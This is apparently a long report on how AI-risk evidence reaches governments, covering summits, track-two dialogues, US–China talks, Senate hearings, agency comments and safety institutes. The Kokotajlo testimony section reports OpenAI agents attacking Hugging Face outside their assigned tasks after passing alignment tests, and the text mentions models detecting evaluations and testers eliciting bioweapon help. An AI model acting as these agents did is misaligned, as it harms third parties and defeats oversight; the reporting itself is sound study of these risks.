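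Britain called its event the AI Safety Summit, but France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. France and India wanted to attract investment. The guest list also grew to include governments that cared more about access to AI than about its most extreme risks. American policy changed too when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

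Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly the opposite reason, as its government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits and set no limits on advanced models. The summits have thus gained signatories while committing them to less on severe risks. Researchers still attend and produce the Safety Report, but the hosts have given safety a smaller share of the programme.

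### One commitment, from Seoul to Paris

The companies' promises at Seoul are easier to check than most summit texts because they came with a deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit nine months later. Each framework would define the level of severe risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release any model they could not keep below it.

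Four more companies joined later, for a total of 20. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published theirs in the weeks around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed in Seoul, so at most nine of the 12 wrote theirs because of the Seoul summit. xAI released only a draft in time for Paris and finished it in August.

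Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would stop work on a profitable model, because it sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The commitments named no one to check compliance and included no penalty.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said at Seoul that they would work on thresholds for severe risks, with the Paris summit as the target date, but the Paris statement contained none. In 2025, California made part of the companies' commitments law by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

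### Chinese and Western scientists

A track-two dialogue is a meeting of experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. Official talks between governments are called track one. The best-known track-two dialogue on AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

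The organisers invite a few dozen people, who discuss a short statement and then sign it by name. In Beijing in March 2024 the signatories proposed "red lines" for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

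Because the scientists signed by name, the statements are clear evidence of agreement among those who attended. They do not show what most Chinese or Western researchers believe, since scientists who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk are more likely than others to take it seriously. They do show that eminent Chinese and Western scientists can support the same specific limits, and that concern about these risks is not only Western.

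At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, that agreement did not extend to the pace of AI development. The speakers favoured working with the United States on safety but opposed slowing down, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had called for more caution. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation. He objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake decide the pace.

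### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has instead sought agreement on which research is most needed. It brought together more than 100 people in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and each meeting led to an edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The meetings are not purely track-two, because a government organises them and officials contribute. Singapore is well placed to host them because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

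A steering committee of 14 led the second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Five of its members work at Chinese institutions, one is a Singaporean official, and one comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers. The committee includes all four conveners of the International Dialogues, so the two projects are not independent evidence of what scientists think. The listed contributors came from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, but nobody from the American institute.

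The organisers invited the participants. For the first edition, they circulated a draft and revised it after participants commented. In the second edition's executive summary, Bengio and Kankanhalli's group reports "a high level of expert agreement" on research priorities but gives no vote, survey or list of dissents to show how strong that agreement was. A contributor's name is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a signature on one of the Dialogues' short statements. The document is also far longer than those statements, and few contributors can have studied all of it equally closely.

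The first edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second added a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI failures and misuse. Bengio and colleagues included it because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They reported, for example, that new AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

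The new edition also gives high priority to research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The contributors estimate that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and nobody can recall one after its release. They therefore asked for tests that deliberately retrain such a model for harmful purposes before its release, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that later retraining cannot easily restore it. Another priority is to design evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These include giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it.

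Rival companies and countries could agree on this list because they gave up little by doing so. Bengio and colleagues argue that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. They describe the document as a scientific consensus on technical research rather than as policy. The contributors did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is, who should pay for the research, or whether any company should stop development.

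The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 agreed on red lines that AI systems must never cross, but nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system had crossed one. Two years later, the Singapore Consensus made it a research priority to define clear red lines that developers could apply. Several of the same people led both efforts.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that better research will not be enough. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that they need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Only governments can impose such incentives, although a meeting of scientists can recommend them.

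### How a track-two dialogue reaches officials

Ideas from these meetings reach governments most directly through people who have a role in both. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in the International Dialogues and sits on the Singapore steering committee, has chaired the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance. Other participants brief ministries when they return home, or later take government jobs. Officials sometimes attend in a private capacity, which lets them hear how the other side might respond to a proposal without committing their government to it. Ideas can also spread through the press. In October 2026 a Chinese state newspaper reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, under the headline *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026).

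In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Brookings and Tsinghua had run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members had discussed military uses of AI, including the danger of automating nuclear decisions. The subject and timing are consistent with the dialogue having contributed to the agreement.

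There are other explanations. The United States had already made human control of nuclear decisions its policy in 2022, so Biden did not need a track-two meeting to persuade him. China's leaders may have had military reasons, or may have wanted a friendly announcement at the end of Biden's term. Telling these explanations apart would require Chinese records of who advised Xi and when.

The influence of most track-two (unofficial) meetings is hard to trace. Confidentiality lets participants speak freely, but it also hides the evidence of influence. Officials rarely say where they got an idea, and several groups may have given them the same one. Organisers also have a reason to claim credit, because they need to show their funders results. Historians could trace the idea of "black boxes" (sealed seismic stations for monitoring a nuclear test ban) from Pugwash to Khrushchev because the scientists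 had published their proposal and his letter later became public. The AI dialogues are too recent for such records to be available.

### The United Nations in 2026

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Unlike at the summits, no host can leave a government out, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can also take part. The UN Panel's annual report guarantees scientists a place on the programme. With so many participants, a two-day meeting leaves little time for each speaker. The co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

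The UN Security Council has heard from AI experts several times. In July 2023 it heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University spoke. Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford followed in September 2025.

At a briefing on 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei warned the Council about the risks of AI, according to an Associated Press report that month. Ministers may listen more closely to a warning from someone who profits from the product, but the two men have the same conflict of interest as other industry insiders. A briefing does not oblige the Council to act, and the United States or China, the two countries with the most to lose from limits on AI, could veto any legally binding resolution.

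### The US–China dialogue

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments had held one official meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

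The new dialogue first met in New York in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese financial site 華尔街见闻. A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a further round for November and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

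In November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials then set the second round of talks for 27 November and began to settle its agenda and participants, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that round took place.

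Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an interview the next day, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that use AI, and then described the agreement as covering major military operations.

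The difference matters because an army that keeps a human in charge of launching an offensive could still let software choose individual targets. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking it. Competition also limits what the dialogue can do. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

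Scientists have had no visible part in the official talks. The Chinese accounts of the September round name the two politicians who led it and mention trade teams, but no researchers. Technical advisers may have helped without being mentioned, and preparations for the second round included choosing participants. Unlike talks about tariffs, talks about testing methods need people who know how to test a model.

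In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained what the two governments would have to do to set up the channel. Each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and employ technical staff who could judge this, perhaps at existing safety institutes. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on the most serious cases, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers.

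Some of this work overlaps with what scientists have already done unofficially. The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors included employees of leading American and Chinese companies, listed shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities two months before the September summit. The governments may not have taken the idea from it, since a series of real incidents had made the need obvious. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Seoul companies promised in 2024 to decide this for themselves, but the American and Chinese governments have not yet said whether they will address it jointly.

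## Whose evidence reaches legislators and government agencies?

Scientists had no visible part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, but legislators and government agencies have regular ways of hearing from them at home. Legislative committees invite witnesses to hearings, and agencies ask the public for written comments. Legislators also attend private briefings, where the organiser picks the experts and outsiders may never learn what they said. Most research on these channels is about the United States.

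### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, committee members and their staff suggest witnesses, and the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite. Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed?* that the minority party has had the right since 1970 to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A committee can invite as many people as it likes and can legally compel someone to appear, although most are eager to come. Witnesses usually submit a written statement, summarise it aloud in about five minutes and then answer questions.

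Committees use hearings to collect views on legislation, oversee government agencies and investigate events. Senate committees also use them to question the president's nominees. Because hearings are public, committee members can also use them to promote their party's position. A chair who has already made up her mind may invite witnesses mainly because they agree with her.

Daniel Kokotajlo had five minutes to address a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He used to forecast the progress of AI at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), published two days later, gives the text of his talk, which runs to roughly 1,000 words. He warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to automate AI research, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. People would then, he said,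 depend on explanations written by AI systems to understand what those systems were doing.

Kokotajlo's main example was an incident in July 2026, when about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. He said the agents had known this was outside their assigned tasks and had earlier scored reasonably well on tests of alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend. Like the International AI Safety Report, he warned that such tests were becoming less reliable.

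He recommended greater transparency because METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research and development. He estimated that this work used around half of the two companies' computing power and suggested 10% as a possible target.

In five minutes, Kokotajlo gave senators a forecast, a recent example and two specific requests, all on the public record. He did not have time to justify the forecast, which he presented as a personal guess. He was also arguing for particular policies, as Pielke's issue advocate does, so a senator would need the longer written statement or another witness to judge his case. Senators also have some chance to test a claim by asking questions. In House hearings between 1997 and 2016, witnesses spoke about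 1,900 words on average, including their answers, which is roughly twice the length of Kokotajlo's talk.

### Whom Congress invites

Ban and colleagues collected records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted them by their organisation. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Corporations, trade associations and farming organisations together supplied 17%, universities and think tanks 8.5%, and labour unions 2.3%. The share of researchers grew over the period, but the total number of witnesses fell to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak.

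A witness's affiliation is a poor guide to their independence, since a think tank that depends on corporate donations falls into the same category as a public university. It does give some indication of the kind of testimony they will offer. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in the House transcripts and found that officials and researchers used the highest proportion of them, while private citizens and representatives of religious groups used the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony, and a witness can use analytical language to say something false.

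Committees also invite different people at different stages. House committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporations to hearings with no bill attached, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a specific bill. Ban and colleagues infer that committees first try to understand a problem and later want to know who will support or oppose their solution. If so, a researcher with evidence about testing AI models has a better chance of being invited before anyone has drafted a bill.

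Party politics also affects who is invited. When one party controlled the House and the other the presidency, the share of House committee invitations going to executive branch officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share going to researchers rose by about two points, from an average of about 9%. The fall in officials' share was concentrated in subjects that the president had emphasised in the annual State of the Union speech. Committees may therefore invite some researchers partly because they distrust the president's staff.

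Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific questions for its committees, and a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that after the office closed, the two House committees that had requested the most reports from it reduced the share of researchers among their witnesses by at least 24% compared with other committees.

Ban and colleagues think the office's staff had helped committees find suitable scientists and judge between competing experts. But the comparison covers only two committees. The same reform also cut committee staff across the House, so the closure may not explain the whole decline. Congress still gets technical help from other support agencies and from science fellows on members' staffs.

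### Six Senate hearings on AI

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed all 15 hours of testimony. She writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but this depends on how one counts the 21 witnesses.

Leach lists eight of the 21 witnesses solely as members of the technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. She gives three more a mixed label; Yoshua Bengio, for example, is listed under both academia and the industry. Another two had left the industry, one of them William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who appeared at the hearing for insiders. The other eight were academics, representatives of media companies and a state official. The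 industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first eight are counted, and 62% if the mixed and former members are included. At one point Leach gives the figure as ten out of sixteen, which does not match her own list. No witness came from a labour union.

Leach marked passages of up to six lines and grouped them to find common themes. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

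Her best evidence is that a witness's caution was missing from a senator's later remarks. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he did not think a pause in AI development would happen, although he knew some experts had called for one.

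Leach's examples are less convincing as evidence that senators learned these ideas from the industry. She quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia saying that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The idea of great benefits also came from outside industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call for a pause, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

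Thematic analysis depends on the reader's judgement. Leach set out to look for shared beliefs that might hide the industry's power, and she reports no second coder who read the transcripts independently. She also gives no count of how often each idea came up or was challenged, so her quotations show that the three ideas were present in the hearings but not that they dominated them.

Some events also fit poorly with her conclusion that these ideas made senators reluctant to regulate. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a plan for a licensing system, which Congress did not pass. A critic could reply that licences suit large companies because they keep out smaller rivals, so the plan does not prove that the senators resisted the industry's influence.

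### Closed briefings

Leach could check who said what because the hearings were public. No such check was possible for the "AI Insight Forums", nine closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, and three other senators organised between September and December 2023. More than 150 guests attended in total. At the first forum, about half of the roughly 20 guests were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers also attended. Later forums dealt with narrower subjects, such as jobs, elections and catastrophic risks.

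Schumer hoped that privacy would encourage a frank discussion. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, complained that technology billionaires were addressing senators behind closed doors and that senators could not question them openly. Hawley refused to attend the first forum for similar reasons. Some participants published written statements, but outsiders could not see which arguments the senators had challenged.

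In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap that proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development but left most decisions about regulation to the existing committees. A coalition of campaign groups responded with a "shadow report", accusing the senators of putting the industry's interests first. The forums may have strengthened the case for the spending, but the $32 billion figure came from a national commission that had reported in 2021. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was also a guest at the first forum.

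Senator Bernie Sanders chose a very different group of experts for a private briefing on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported a few days beforehand that three people would speak to senators of both parties for an hour. They were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the campaigning Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The programme included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Cotra's knowledge of the incident would be useful to senators because she did not work for the company responsible. But Hinton and Tegmark were well known for urging caution, and senators would hear from no one with the opposite view.

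Campaign groups also organise their own briefings. In Britain, Leticia García of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, reported in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments in about six months. By the end of that year, around 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the group's call for binding rules. Few private meetings produce such a visible result. It is unclear how many of these parliamentarians changed their minds, because politicians who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation to a briefing.

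Both the industry and its critics benefit from private meetings, because no opponent is there to point out mistakes. Opponents may not be invited to a public hearing either, but they can at least watch the recording and write to the committee.

### Proposals for a select committee

Kokotajlo gave his warning about automated AI research to the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Congress has no committee devoted to AI, so any panel that can connect AI to its own responsibilities may hold a hearing on it. A select committee, which Congress sets up for a particular subject, would bring this work together and let a few members and their staff specialise.

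The idea of a congressional select committee on AI gained support in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee, and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to the House Democratic leadership. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the House in November. Some members privately disliked the plan because it might take subjects away from their own committees.

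One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The legislator still supported a select committee, because it could study AI so that other members' staff would not have to. But this would also give one committee chair much more influence over which AI experts Congress hears.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint select committee, with members from both the House and the Senate. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, considers the threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for decisive action. How much the committee could do would depend on the powers Congress gave it. The House's select committee on the climate crisis, which ran from 2019 to 2022, could hold hearings and write reports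 but could not send bills to the full House.

### Written comments to federal agencies

A federal agency that plans a new rule normally publishes a draft and invites written comments. Agencies also issue requests for information before they have a draft. Each proposal or request has its own public file, called a docket. Because anyone can comment, written consultations might seem the fairest way to collect evidence.

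Tran and colleagues studied comments sent to government agencies about AI. They searched the government's official journal for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model", and from the 208 results kept 40 dockets at ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. Individuals had written about 80% of the short comments, so the study describes organisations much better than it describes the general public.

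They then used a language model to find the citations in the remaining comments, including links, footnotes and entries in reference lists. To check the model, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. At least 80% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found at least 81% of the citations they had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government publications and other websites, mostly using software, and people checked samples of the results.

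Long comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. The model also accounted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times. At a typical length, a business comment had about four citations and a university comment had nearly ten, or 2.4 times as many. The table shows citations relative to a business comment, which is set to 1.

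| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (no clear difference) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 (no clear difference) |

Universities mainly cited research. Civil society groups cited more of every type of source than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, a broad category that includes news articles, company blogs and technical reports. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as the firms they often represent. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms describe their experience and their associations make the legal argument.

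The groups differed less in their use of preprints, which made up 41.9% of research citations overall. Raw shares ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the researchers found no clear difference between the groups after allowing for comment length and differences between individual organisations. Ignoring preprints would therefore affect the industry's evidence about as much as everyone else's.

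Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, supplied 55% of the citations of commenters' own work. In a sample of cited works, 40% of those in university comments came from the commenter's own institution, compared with 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues' figures therefore do not support the statement in their discussion that businesses most often referred to their own research. Of the works businesses cited from their own research, 64% were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

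Tran and colleagues describe a collection of 40 dockets but do not explain why all 2,664 comments in one of their main statistical models come from only 26 of them. The other 14 may have had no comments that met the criteria. If so, the results cover a narrower range of government decisions than the full collection of 40.

### Why citations do not show influence

Suppose an agency is considering compulsory tests for AI models before release. A university sends it ten studies supporting the tests. A developer opposes them in a letter with no citations, claiming that they would delay each model by six months, and the agency drops the plan. Officials may have believed the developer's estimate, feared a lawsuit or followed orders from the White House, and counting citations would not show which.

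The developer's estimate also comes from private records, so there is no published source to cite and outsiders cannot easily check it. If companies gain control over regulators through information that only they hold, their comments might contain few citations, so citation counts are a poor measure of this kind of advantage.

Tran and colleagues accept that they did not measure influence. Many of the proposals and requests had not led to a regulation, so they often had no final rule to compare with the comments. They also did not record whether a comment that cited a study supported or attacked it.

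Researchers usually study influence by comparing a draft rule with the final one and looking for changes that commenters had requested. In the literature that Tran and colleagues review, early studies found little sign that businesses had special influence, while later studies with more data found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This suggests that good evidence can help, although officials have a reason to describe themselves as open to it.

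Agencies' references to comments are not a reliable sign of influence either. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argued that they did so to protect their decisions in court.

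### What state committees wrote about AI risk

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had appointed committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 that had published a report. They compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database of over 700 risks from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
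|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 48% | 0% |

The states agreed with researchers that discrimination and misinformation were important risks, but largely ignored the most extreme ones. Only three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned an AI system that pursues its own goals. The reports also discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector, from health to transport, and described only benefits for agriculture.

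These differences do not prove that the committees misread the research. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the database draws on documents that researchers wrote to classify AI risks, whereas a committee answers its state's questions. Ten of the 18 states asked how AI could improve government services, and a biased benefits system is more relevant to that question than a biological weapon. Most of the reports also date from 2023 and 2024, well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

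The choice of advisers may explain part of the gap. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found that in most states, industry, government and academic experts had a more central role than unions or community groups. They did not test whether committees with more industry advisers wrote less about risk. Industry influence would also not easily explain why half the reports discussed systems that work worse for some groups of people, since companies have little to gain from drawing attention to this problem.

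Many of the reports recommended training people to use AI and assessing the risks of systems before deployment. Others mainly recommended more study. Vermont's committee advised against new state regulation of AI, and Connecticut's asked for a permanent advisory committee. Migineishvili and colleagues cite an earlier study that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have persuaded legislators to act, but a state that already wants to regulate AI is also more likely to appoint a committee.

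## What changes when governments employ the experts themselves?

Hearings and study committees consult outside experts for a few hours or months. A government can instead employ its own experts to check what companies and campaigners tell it. The US Congress did this from 1972 to 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Since 2023, about ten governments have set up AI safety institutes.

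### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Congress got much of its technical advice from the president's agencies and from researchers who wanted funding. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Congressional Research Service's history of that office.

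A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment and appointed its director. Any committee chair could request a study, either on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member. The evenly divided board gave the minority party more influence than it had elsewhere in Congress.

OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, though the office also hired many contractors. The law barred it from running laboratories, so its staff judged existing evidence. Its assessments informed debate without recommending a policy, which made the office close to what Pielke calls an honest broker.

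Critics most often complained that OTA was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and sometimes appeared after Congress had voted. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, especially after a 1984 study cast doubt on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The conservative Heritage Foundation praised the office's quality control but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director chose three reviewers, whom Heritage considered unsympathetic to missile defence, and they advised him not to withdraw the study. OTA avoided making recommendations but was still drawn into the dispute, because a finding that a weapon would not work weakened the case for buying it.

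Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut spending. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a paper from that period, quotes their Senate policy committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the cut, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said that other agencies duplicated its work. Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed moving most of its staff to the Research Service with about two-thirds of the budget. Congress did not enact his plan, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995, as Houghton recorded in *In Memoriam* (1995), a tribute to its staff.

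Congress later paid the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to build up much of the same expertise. This weakens Packard's argument about duplication. GAO ran a first trial assessment in 2002, and its science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to its *Science and Technology* (2025). From 2019 to early 2025 the team published 32 in-depth assessments, two of them on generative AI. It also produces two-page briefings in three months and answers some questions within 24 hours, which addresses the complaint that OTA was slow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* outlines a study, begun in May 2026, of how attackers and defenders use AI.

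Congress could still reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), because it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. It would have to fund OTA and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### How the British institute turns tests into advice

OTA's staff reviewed what others had found, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute runs its own experiments on AI models. It began in April 2023 as a government task force with £100 million and became an institute at the Bletchley summit that November. The American institute started with $10 million.

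Britain used some of that money to compete with AI companies for staff. The institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung came from OpenAI and Yarin Gal from the University of Oxford. The institute's first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models.

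Staff also leave government institutes for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic soon after leaving the institute in 2025. Institutes need staff who know how companies train models, but those staff may hope to work for the companies later and so hesitate to offend them. No public evidence shows that this has led an institute to soften a test result.

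The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions, then set the models difficult tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. They report the results to the developer, which can improve its safeguards before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that the institute, unlike a regulator, cannot approve or ban a model. In at least one case, its testers found ways to get help with biological weapons from a model, and the developer blocked them before launch. Such advice can reduce a risk without a minister making a decision.

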